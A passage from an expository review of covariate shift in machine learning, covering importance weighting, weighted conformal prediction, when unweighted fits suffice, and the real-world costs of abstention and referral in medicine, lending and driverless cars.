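Coverage is also an average over the target, and a set that contains every label is always right. At a shift of 3, 47% of inputs get such sets, so the remaining sets could contain the true label only 81% of the time and the 90% guarantee would still hold. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for numerical labels, no method can guarantee coverage at each individual input without assumptions, unless its intervals have infinite average length. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026)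 addresses this problem more directly by using importance weights to choose which inputs to answer and limiting the loss on those inputs.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on measurements of aircraft wing noise with five input variables. They required 90% coverage and used 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction had an average coverage of 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with one. Under the shift, weighting raised average coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. Coverage with weighting varied more between splits than ordinary coverage did without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully accounted for this when the weights were exact.

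### Guarantees for one calibration set

These guarantees are averages over the calibration samples developers might have drawn, but a deployed system uses only one. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that even without a shift, coverage is below the target for about half of all calibration samples. The same was true of weighted conformal prediction in the paper's simulations. In safety-critical uses, developers may want 95% confidence that the system they deploy meets its coverage target.

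*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) gives a high-probability guarantee for coverage and for other kinds of loss, such as the rate of false alarms. The method starts with the most cautious threshold and tests whether the calibration data rule out a target loss above the limit. If they do, it moves to a slightly less cautious threshold, and it stops when the evidence is no longer strong enough. The tests use importance-weighted calibration losses, so they need no target labels.

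The main alternative is rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration example with probability w(x) divided by the largest weight. The examples it keeps follow the target distribution, but there may be few of them. On a simulated fraud-detection task and an image-classification task, Almeida and colleagues' method was less conservative than rejection sampling. It missed fewer frauds while controlling false alarms, and it returned smaller sets of image labels.

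In Pournaderi's analysis, this advantage appears to depend on the shift. In his main example, a small group makes up 0.05% of the source and 1% of the target and has a weight of about 21. Rejection sampling keeps only about 5% of the calibration examples. He proves a guarantee for weighted conformal prediction that depends mainly on the average weight in the highest-weight part of the target. The size of that part equals the permitted error rate, here 5%, and its average weight is 5.2. The guarantee is therefore about as strong as it would be with a fifth of the examples and no shift.

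A larger shift removes this advantage. Dark, wet pictures make up 60% of the target in the driving example, so the 5% of the target with the largest weights has an average weight of 30. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the main version of Pournaderi's guarantee requires about 2,000 calibration pictures, and with 1,000 the method returns "any label" for every picture. Rejection sampling keeps 33 of the 1,000 on average, and 29 are enough, because if the threshold is the highest of 29 scores, the probability that more than 10% of target pictures score above it is at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. For 95% coverage, rejection sampling would need to keep 59 pictures, which takes about 1,770 calibration pictures.

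### When the weights are estimated

The guarantees above assume that the weights are correct. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which extended conformal prediction to other losses, left the full study of estimated weights to future work. Pournaderi shows that errors in the weights can reduce coverage by at most half their average absolute size over the source, once the estimated weights are scaled to average 1. For example, if the developers believe that dark, wet pictures make up 50% of the route when the true figure is 60%, coverage could fall from 90% to 80%. The loss may be smaller, because errors in the weights affect coverage only if they are related to the scores. If developers know upper and lower limits on each weight, they can keep the full guarantee by using the less favourable limit for each score, although the sets become larger.

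The method used to estimate the weights also matters. In Tibshirani and colleagues' experiment, logistic regression could represent the true weights exactly. Random forests, which are more flexible, gave the same average coverage, but some of their intervals were much longer. In about 2% of cases, they gave an input a 100% probability of coming from the target, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probabilities at 99%. Pournaderi found that logistic regression of the right form was accurate enough to guarantee 95% coverage with 95% confidence, but that a kernel method for estimating weights in five dimensions was not, mainly because it produced very large weights.

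Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, found that coverage can fall well below the required level when the weights have no upper limit or must be learned. They estimate capped weights directly, measure how much weight the cap removes, and raise the required coverage by that amount, so the cap leads to larger sets instead of a hidden bias. In Pournaderi's example, removing all of the small group's extra weight would raise the required coverage by only about one percentage point. In the driving example, a cap of 10 removes 40% of the total weight, so the required coverage would rise from 90% to 130% and the method could only return "any label".

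For images, the weights can be too hard to estimate. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) avoid this step in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*. They use labelled source data and unlabelled target data to learn a threshold that varies with the input. They prove that coverage reaches the required level, up to a small error that they can control. They report that their method outperformed existing ones in tests on crime statistics, an image collection and exam questions for a language model.

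Controlling risk is also difficult when a system's own decisions cause the shift, because its past predictions then affect which inputs arrive later. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) extends weighted risk control to this case. Its method also works for ordinary covariate shift if developers can measure the shift well enough to calculate weights.

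## When the unweighted model is enough

Importance weighting and conservative prediction both rest on the assumption that the unweighted model goes wrong under a large shift. This assumption is false if the model is well-specified and the sample is large enough. Weighting then adds variance for no benefit, and a conservative predictor withholds answers that the unweighted model would have got right. This is a serious objection to treating weighting and conservative prediction as the only options, though its strength depends on how often models are well-specified and whether developers can tell when they are.

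### The theorem for well-specified models

Shimodaira compared the unweighted fit only with weighted fits, in the limit of large samples. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares the unweighted fit with every possible method and covers finite samples. Maximum likelihood estimation is the unweighted fit, because it chooses the parameters with the lowest average log loss on the source data.

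Their result uses the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the average log loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. Let I_S be this matrix for the source and I_T the matrix for the target. With n source examples, I_S⁻¹/n is roughly the variance of the fitted parameters, and I_T determines how much errors in the parameters cost on the target. The excess loss, meaning the loss above that of the true parameters, is therefore of the order of

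Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Without a shift, the two matrices cancel and the trace equals d, the number of parameters.

Ge and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the excess loss of the unweighted fit is at most a constant times log(d/δ) times this quantity. They also proved that for any method there are true parameters at which the expected excess loss is at least a fiftieth of this quantity. Apart from the constant and the logarithm, then, no method can do better than the unweighted fit in the worst case. Neither proof assumes a limit on the weights, but both assume a smooth loss and enough data, and the upper bound also assumes a single best fit.

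The trace is easy to calculate for linear regression. If the d inputs are independent standard normal variables in the source, and in the target their mean is a distance r away and each variance is s², the trace is r² + s²d. The table applies this formula to shifts from the earlier examples.

| Shift | Mean squared weight | Trace without the shift | Trace with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input moves by 3 | 8,103 | 1 | 10 |
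| 100 inputs each move by 0.3 | 8,103 | 100 | 109 |
| One input's variance rises from 1 to 2 | infinite | 1 | 2 |

The shift in the second row reduces the effective sample size of 10,000 examples to about one, but it raises the error of the unweighted fit by only 9%. The weights depend on every difference between the source and target inputs, while the trace depends only on the differences that matter for estimating the parameters.

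In a more extreme example from the paper, the source inputs for a logistic regression lie on the surface of a sphere of radius √d, and the target inputs lie on the same sphere moved sideways by a distance r, in a direction that has no effect on the label. The two surfaces barely intersect, so almost no target input could occur in the source, and importance weights don't exist. The trace is still only of order d + r². However, the guarantee requires a sample size of order d⁴(1 + r⁶), which is over 7 million for d = 10 and r = 3, although Ge and colleagues say this figure may be higher than necessary.

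### A regression with and without the right model

Suppose y = bx plus noise, and the model is a straight line through the origin. The inputs follow the earlier normal example, with a shift of 3 and 10,000 source examples. In units of the noise variance, the variance of the unweighted slope is 1/10,000. The average of x² on the target is 10, so the expected excess squared error there is 10/10,000, or 0.001.

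For the importance-weighted fit, the large-sample formula replaces the 10 with

E_source[w² x²] / E_target[x²] = 37 exp(9) / 10,

which is about 30,000, and the excess error becomes about 3. A sample of 10,000 almost never contains the extreme inputs that dominate this formula, so the excess error is typically about 0.04, still some 40 times that of the unweighted fit.

A conservative method would also do badly here. The source density at the target's centre is only 1.1% of the target density, so the robust regression described earlier would rely almost entirely on its base distribution there. The unweighted line's slope is typically wrong by about 0.01, so it predicts almost perfectly at the same point.

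Now suppose that the true relation is y = x², with no noise, and the model is still a straight line through the origin. The best slope for any distribution of inputs is the average of x³ divided by the average of x². On the source, positive and negative values of x³ cancel, so the unweighted slope approaches 0 as the sample grows. On the target, the averages are 36 and 10, so the best slope is 3.6. The mean squared error on the target is 138 with a slope of 0 and 8.4 with a slope of 3.6. If the model includes an intercept, the unweighted fit still has an error of 119, compared with 2 for the best line.

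Weighting helps a great deal here, even though the effective sample size is still about one. With 10,000 examples, the weighted slope is typically about 3, which gives an error of about 12. The large variance of the weights matters less because the bias of the unweighted fit is much larger. Ge and colleagues also confirm that weighting can be better under misspecification, although their finite-sample guarantee for the weighted fit requires an upper limit on the weights.

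A developer would easily notice this misfit, because a straight line also fits y = x² badly on the source. Adding an x² term would make the model well-specified, and weighting would again be unnecessary.

### Flexible models

Developers can also use a model flexible enough to follow almost any curve. Theorists have mostly studied kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus λ times a measure of the fitted curve's roughness. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) analysed the case in which the true curve belongs to the model's family and no weight exceeds B. They proved that the unweighted version, with the right λ, has the lowest possible worst-case error up to logarithmic factors. Developers need to know B to choose λ, but they don't need the individual weights.

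With n examples, the worst-case error is roughly what n/B examples would give without a shift. In the driving example, B is 30, so 1,000 pictures would give about the same error as 33 without a shift. This is much more pessimistic than Ge and colleagues' result because it covers the least favourable source and target with weights up to B, whereas the trace applies to one particular pair.

The penalty also has to be smaller under a larger shift, because smoothing error can be up to B times as large on the target as on the source. For one common type of kernel, the best λ is proportional to B^(−1/3), so with B = 30 it is about a third of its value without a shift. Developers who tune λ on held-out source data would tend to smooth too much.

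An unweighted fit can fail even when the true curve is in the family. Ma and colleagues also studied a version that replaces the penalty with a strict limit on roughness, set to the roughness of the true curve. Without a shift, both versions are optimal. If B, the upper limit on the weights, grows in proportion to n^(2/3), the error of the strict version never approaches zero on some problems, while the error of the penalised version shrinks as n^(−2/9). When the weights have no upper limit but a finite mean square, they proved optimality for a weighted fit with truncated weights.

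Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied families of kernel models that do not contain the true curve. They proved that the unweighted fit converges to the family's best approximation for the source inputs, while the importance-weighted fit converges to the best one for the target inputs. More data does not close the gap between these approximations. If the family contains the true curve, both approximations equal it.

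In simulations with source inputs centred at 0 and target inputs centred at 1.5, the best unweighted fit had a slightly lower error than the best weighted one when the true curve was smooth, but weighting helped when the curve was almost a step. The kernel can approximate a step arbitrarily closely, so in theory enough data would have made weighting unnecessary. But a flexible model can still be effectively misspecified if the sample is small or the penalty is heavy.

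*Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Covariate and Target Shifts* (Gogolashvili, 2023) adds that this benefit of flexibility is specific to covariate shift. If the label proportions change instead, a larger family of models does not remove the bias. Most experiments on weighting in neural networks change the proportions or weights of labels or groups, so they provide only indirect evidence about covariate shift.

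### Neural networks that fit every training example

Large neural networks can usually fit all their training labels, and importance weights then often have little effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with relative class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the weights and that number. Networks with different weights agreed on the labels of individual images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

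The log loss largely explains why importance weights can have little effect on a trained network. Let z be the score by which a network favours the correct label. When z is large, the loss is close to exp(−z), and multiplying it by a weight of 30 is the same as subtracting 3.4 from z. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making all the scores larger, so a fixed difference of 3.4 eventually becomes negligible. For linear models, the boundary approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. Giving an example a weight of 30 is like including 30 copies of it, which does not move that boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a theory of this effect for neural networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

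Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to methods that change the weights during training, including most versions of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each training step moves the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label exactly, so all weightings that reach zero error end at the same model. For very wide neural networks, they proved that the weighted and unweighted predictions become almost identical. A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it is heavy enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. This helps explain why Sagawa and colleagues needed heavy penalties or early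 stopping before group DRO made much difference.

These results have limits. Zhai and colleagues assume linear or extremely wide networks trained to convergence. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weights on BERT, an early language model, took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune it for three or four. Removing examples from one class, unlike reducing their weight, had a lasting effect on Byrd and Lipton's image classifier.

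The effect of weighting also depends on the loss. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replaced the log loss with one that falls more slowly as the score z grows, for example as 1/z. A weight of 30 is then equivalent to dividing z by 30, and its effect does not fade at large scores. On image datasets with unbalanced classes or groups, test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with a weighted log loss. However, the usual importance weights were not the best ones. In the paper's theoretical example, when one class has ten times as many examples as the other, the best weight for the smaller class is about 1,000 instead of 10.

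*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that learn the weights during training. Zhai and colleagues' theorem would apply to these methods too if the weights settle at positive values and training reaches zero error. But weights can still matter in practice. In Jiao and colleagues' 2026 experiments, they raised or lowered accuracy on one dataset by several percentage points, depending on the method used to calculate them.

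None of this shows that the unweighted network is good enough. If weighted and unweighted training lead to the same network, weighting is pointless, but that network may still be wrong on the target distribution.

### What networks predict far from their training data

How dangerous this is depends on what a network does with unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is usually close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. With log loss, that best prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data. With a loss for numerical labels that also scores the predicted uncertainty, it is the average label with a wide margin of error.

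They observed this drift on eight datasets with three different losses. To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training data. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant. One test was less convincing because they made the shift larger by keeping only the Amazon reviews that the model had misclassified, and models are often less confident about such cases even without a shift.

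In Kang and colleagues' explanation, the layers of a trained network respond mainly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's bias terms, which are numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. Together, these terms produce something close to the best constant prediction. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks learn this constant before they begin to use the input.

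This tendency can make an unweighted network's decisions cautious without any explicit correction for the shift. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer to an image-classification task. The reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming the same class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. As the images became less familiar, these networks abstained more often, and their reward advantage over ordinary classifiers grew. The two did about equally well on familiar images. However, the ordinary classifiers were a weak baseline because they had no way to abstain. A stronger test would have let them abstain below 80% confidence, the threshold these rewards imply.

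Drifting towards a constant is not always safe. If only 5% of the training pictures contain a pedestrian, a detector trained with log loss would drift towards 95% confidence that the road is clear. Predictions also sometimes move further from the constant instead. This happened when an adversary altered images to fool a digit classifier, and when photographs of faces contained speckled noise. The noise made a network overestimate people's ages, perhaps because the network treated rough texture as wrinkles.

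Kang and colleagues tested standard image networks and the language model DistilBERT, all tiny by 2026 standards. Whether the largest current models behave the same way is an open question. For a model that writes text, the best constant prediction would be the overall frequency of each word, which would not give a cautious answer to a question.

### Why good specification is hard to confirm

Ge and colleagues argue that their theorem is increasingly relevant because modern models are large enough to represent almost any relation. But a model family that large usually also contains many wrong relations that fit the source data equally well. The theorem excludes this case by requiring I_S to be invertible, which means that the source data determine every parameter. Networks with more parameters than examples generally do not meet this condition, and Ge and colleagues leave them to future work.

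With a small model, the source data can reveal some specification errors but not all. In the regression example, suppose the true relation is y = bx + 0.01x². With 10,000 source examples, a standard test for curvature would miss the quadratic term more than half the time. Omitting it would add about 0.014 times the noise variance to the unweighted line's target error. This is 14 times the error from estimating the slope, but still small.

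A bend in the true relation above x = 4 could do far more damage. The source data would probably contain no sign of it, as with the two labelling rules that differ only in that region. The unweighted line would then pass every check and could give wrong predictions with high confidence on one target input in six. To rule this out, developers would need target labels or an independent reason to believe that the relation stays straight.

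## What caution costs in average accuracy

A conservative predictor avoids confident errors above x = 4 if the true relation bends there, but it withholds or weakens correct answers from the straight line if the relation doesn't bend. Whether this protection is worthwhile depends largely on how often the confident model is right about unfamiliar inputs.

### How accurate a confident prediction must be

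With two labels, a prediction at 98% confidence has a log loss of 0.03 bits if it is right and 5.64 bits if it is wrong. If it is right with probability p, its average loss is

0.03p + 5.64(1 − p),

which is below a coin flip's 1 bit when p is more than about 83%. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives:

| Confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Accuracy needed to beat a coin flip |
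|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.74 bits | 1.32 bits | 55% |
| 80% | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 66% |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 73% |
| 98% | 0.03 bits | 5.64 bits | 83% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 bits | 9.97 bits | 90% |

An overconfident model can therefore be much better than a coin flip. If a detector reports 98% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its average loss is 0.59 bits. Reporting 90% would reduce the loss to 0.47 bits, but reporting 50% would raise it to 1 bit. The weighted and unweighted fits beat the robust classifier on the Nursery dataset because their extrapolations were mostly right.

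Extreme caution raises average loss more when there are many labels. With ten labels, a uniform guess has a loss of 3.32 bits. A prediction that gives one label 98% and spreads the rest evenly needs to be right only about 63% of the time to do better.

### Log loss, error rate and harm

Suppose two detectors each label 1,000 target pictures. Detector A labels 900 correctly and always reports 99% confidence. Detector B labels 850 correctly and always reports 85%. A has the lower error rate, but B has the lower log loss, 0.61 bits compared with 0.68.

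Neither error rate nor log loss is enough to tell which detector does more harm if the car acts on the more likely label. Suppose a missed pedestrian counts as 100 units of harm and needless braking as 1. If A misses 5 pedestrians and causes needless braking 95 times, its errors do 595 units of harm. If B misses 10 and causes needless braking 140 times, its errors do 1,140, so B is more harmful despite its lower log loss. But if 20 of A's 100 errors are missed pedestrians, its harm rises to 2,080 units, and A is more harmful despite its lower error rate.

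Lowering A's confidence from 99% to 90% would reduce its log loss without changing any label, but such rescaling does little to help a system decide which cases to refer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real abstention rules with an ideal one that withholds wrong answers first. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the ideal rule would answer 80% of cases without error, or 90% of cases with 89% accuracy.

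Real systems fall short of this partly because they are more confident in some wrong answers than in some right ones. Rescaling confidence usually keeps the same ranking, so a system that refers its least confident fifth of cases will usually refer the same ones as before. Rabanser and Papernot list distribution shift as a separate source of the shortfall and suggest importance weighting as one remedy. Weighting may therefore help a cautious system abstain on the cases it would get wrong.

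### Average and worst-group accuracy

Several recent studies measured how group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, affects average accuracy. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, used clinical records from MIMIC-IV, which covers intensive-care patients, and GRACE, which covers patients with acute coronary syndrome in several countries. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* used Adult, a census dataset, with a shift in education levels between training and testing.

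| Dataset | Ordinary training (average / worst group) | Group DRO (average / worst group) |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 80.0% / 72.1% | 79.3% / 76.2% |
| GRACE | 95.1% / 93.3% | 94.0% / 90.8% |
| Adult | 55% / 8% | 70% / 56% |

Only MIMIC-IV shows the expected trade-off. Group DRO makes about 70 more errors per 10,000 patients there, even after counting its gain for the worst group. If the worst group is the same under both methods and makes up 5% of patients, accuracy for other patients falls by about one percentage point. Under these assumptions, group DRO makes fewer errors overall only in a hospital where that group exceeds about 19% of patients.

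On GRACE, group DRO was worse by both measures. This loss was avoidable, because Gourabathina and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy by 0.9 points over ordinary training without using group labels. The method corrects a trained model only along the directions in which the model's low-confidence errors concentrate.

On Adult, group DRO improved both measures by a wide margin. One possible reason is that the average depends on the mix of cases in the target. In the earlier example with two classifiers, the one that did better on hard cases had an average accuracy 0.7 points lower than the other when 10% of cases were hard. If 60% were hard, its error rate would be 15%, compared with 26% for the other. Caution can therefore lower average accuracy on source data but raise it on the target.

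The trade-off is also avoidable if one relation between inputs and labels is best for every group and the model can learn it. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) studied models that predict a new case by weighting the labels of known cases. In a simulation where two majority groups made up 90% of the training data, one such model, TabPFN, was only about 31% accurate on the worst group. For a typical minority case, only 23% of the weight went to labels from its own group.

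Kim and colleagues raised that share to 56% by retraining 0.016% of the model's parameters with a robust objective. Across five real datasets, this substantially improved worst-group accuracy and kept the mean over groups competitive. That mean counts every group equally, so it does not measure the accuracy lost on a target in which the majority groups still dominate. In one of Delzer and Bender's tests, on images of squares, group DRO corrected about half of the minority cases but lowered accuracy on the majority groups. In another, majority accuracy stayed high.

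Protecting some groups can also harm a group that the developers did not list. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that every division into groups contains at least one group that is at risk if omitted. Either ordinary training already solves the robust problem for the remaining groups, or some solution to that problem is worse for the omitted group than ordinary training is.

### Accuracy on the cases a system answers

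Abstention raises a classifier's accuracy on the cases it answers by referring the others to experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested this on images of the digestive tract after a shift in image resolution. The classifier was 68.3% accurate when it answered every case and 85.2% accurate when it answered only the most confident quarter. For every 1,000 images, abstention reduces the number of errors from 317 to 37 but requires 750 referrals, or about 2.7 per error avoided. If the experts make no mistakes, then under Chow's rule this policy is better than answering everything only if an error does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a referral.

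Most of the gain came from recognising normal images. Among the cases it answered, the classifier still missed 39% of the abnormal ones, and the referred images contained most of the abnormal cases. High accuracy on the answered cases could falsely reassure a hospital.

Abstention can reduce average accuracy much less. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study of 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women. The researchers used half of the data to set thresholds and the other half to test them. The policy used the AI's prediction alone when that prediction was certain, which was in 38% of examinations, and had two radiologists read the rest. It would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read everything, and the share of women recalled for more tests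 was almost the same. But the study was retrospective, and both halves came from the same screening programme, so it did not test the policy under a shift.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest evaluation of a deployed system among these medical studies. Google and its partners built the system to detect eye damage from diabetes, and it had screened about 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. The researchers, several of them from Google, randomly sampled patients from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. Three ophthalmologists graded each image, and the researchers kept the 4,537 patients on whom all three agreed.

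The system declared 20.9% of the images ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists, and the clinics referred all these patients. Among 600,000 people, that difference would mean about 47,000 more referrals for ungradable images. In return, the system missed none of the 146 severe cases in the sample. It rated four of them as moderate, but the clinics also referred moderate cases. With so few severe cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2%.

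Other clinics have had more trouble with ungradable images. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of similar systems, found that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable in several studies. In another study, the AI rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. Using the AI increased referrals by 72%.

### Overloaded reviewers and ignored alarms

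Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each referral, but a referral also delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this delay by adding a queue. In its model, a system should refer a case only if the expected loss from an error exceeds the combined loss from the review and the extra waiting it causes.

Suppose a reviewer finishes a case in each round with probability μ, and each waiting case adds a loss of h per round. A queue of b cases then adds an average loss of h × b(b + 1) / (2μ) by the time it clears, so one more case adds h(b + 1) / μ. If an error has a loss of 100, a review has a loss of 1, and h and μ are both 0.5, the system should refer any answer that is less than 98% likely to be right when the queue is empty. The threshold falls to 89% with nine cases waiting and to 49% with 49 waiting. These figures ignore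 later arrivals, which would lower the thresholds further.

A large shift makes this worse because it can make many cases uncertain at once. The queue then grows just as the model's answers become less reliable. In one of Saketos and colleagues' tests, on medical exam questions, when reviewers could not keep up, a method that ignored the queue did much worse than their own, which accounted for it. Accounting for the queue made no difference when reviewers finished each case before the next one arrived.

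Their model also assumes that reviewers are always right. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that people tire. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. In their simulations, a reviewer's accuracy rises briefly and then falls as the reviewer handles more cases, for example from a peak of 95% towards 50%. Referring a case to a reviewer who is right 70% of the time adds errors if the model would have been right 80% of the time. Their method, which takes workload into account, was more accurate than existing ones at the same referral rate. The reviewers were simulated, so the size of the effect in a real clinic is uncertain.

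Reviewers may also stop paying attention. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review of hospital software, cites a study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions. One hospital's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which about 44 (92%) were later classed as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

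*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports, so it can't establish the cause. The alerts warned about treatment rather than a model's uncertainty, but a predictor that flags most cases as uncertain could plausibly make its users less vigilant and more likely to override its warnings.

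### Unequal abstention

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases, but the gaps between groups widened. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, answering only half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst group. On the CelebA photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell.

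Answering only when confident lowers a model's accuracy on a group if its most confident answers about that group are also its most mistaken. Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. Suppose the margins in two groups are normally distributed with variance 1, and the mean is 1 in the first group and −0.5 in the second. The model's accuracy is then 84% in the first group and 31% in the second. If the model answers only when its confidence is at least 1, accuracy rises to 96% in the first group and falls to 18% in the second. It answers 52% of cases in the first group and 38% in the second.

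Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom nobody has diagnosed or treated yet. Jones and colleagues included this problem in one of their datasets and found that abstention did not reliably help these patients. When the researchers trained the models with group DRO first, abstention improved accuracy for every group, although small gaps remained on two datasets.

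Referral rates can differ between groups even if accuracy does not. In the Indian study, the system could not grade the images of 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger ones. *Retinograd-AI*, an automated quality check for another kind of retinal image, accepted 39.0% of images from children under 15. It accepted 80.2% from White patients and 67.7% from Asian and mixed patients, but acceptance also varied greatly with the gene behind the disease, which may account for part of this difference. Abstention was more even across genders in *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), where models that predicted pupils' answers abstained on 20% of cases overall and on 19–22% for each gender. Abstention rates were higher for older pupils than for younger ones.

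Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider what such differences mean for loan applicants. Applicants from groups with sparse credit records would wait longer and depend more on the judgment of individual loan officers, who cannot predict repayment better than the model. They argue that this could be unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom. They prefer a system that shows the officer every prediction and flags the uncertain ones, but note that people often misread uncertainty information, so the flags might not improve decisions.

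### When stopping is not safe

An uncertain output helps only if the system can do something safer than act on its best guess. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

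Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that stopped taxis blocked traffic and that the outage also affected mobile networks. A fallback that needs a remote reviewer can therefore fail at the same time as conditions depart from those the model knows. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It responded to the outage by giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That change reduces caution by giving the system more evidence.

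In other settings, the cautious action is expensive. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* simulated a company that orders stock before it knows demand. With DRO, the company typically ordered more in advance and spent less on emergency supplies. This often saved money when demand rose more than the company had planned for. But when stock was cheap to order in advance, DRO became so conservative that the company's total cost was well above its cost with ordinary training.

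### The case for average performance

A system that serves many people can prevent much harm by getting ordinary cases right. Brant and colleagues estimate that the Indian programme had referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019. Some of the patients lived in remote areas without an ophthalmologist. Without treatment, half of eyes with the most advanced form go blind within five years. Across 600,000 people, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy means 6,000 fewer correct diagnoses.

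The programme shows that accuracy and caution can work together, since it referred every ungradable case. But the referrals were useful only because there were clinics to receive them. Suppose 1,000 people have severe disease. One system answers every case and detects 90% of the severe ones, so it finds 900 people. A more cautious system refers a third of all cases, including a third of the severe ones, and detects 99% of the severe cases among the rest. It finds 660 people itself and refers 333. If the clinics can see only half of those referred, and correctly diagnose everyone they see, the cautious system finds about 827 people. It finds more than the first system only if the clinics can see more than 72% of the people it refers.

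## Evidence from robots, decision policies and language models

When a model's predictions guide actions, those actions affect which inputs the model receives next. A drone that attempts a faster landing enters conditions that its flight records don't cover. A chatbot trained to score highly on a scoring model starts to write answers unlike any in that model's training data. Developers partly control these shifts because they choose how far the system may move from familiar inputs. Errors in these systems can also have direct consequences, such as a crash or a payment to the wrong account.

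### Safe exploration with a drone

Engineers have no accurate formula for the forces that air exerts on a drone close to the ground. A controller can learn these forces from flight data, but collecting data on fast landings requires making them, which could cause a crash. In *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, Liu and colleagues used robust regression, the version of the robust classifier for numerical labels, to address this problem. The input is the drone's state, such as its height and velocity, and the label is the force that the standard equations don't account for. Covariate shift holds because a new manoeuvre changes which states the drone visits but not the physics.

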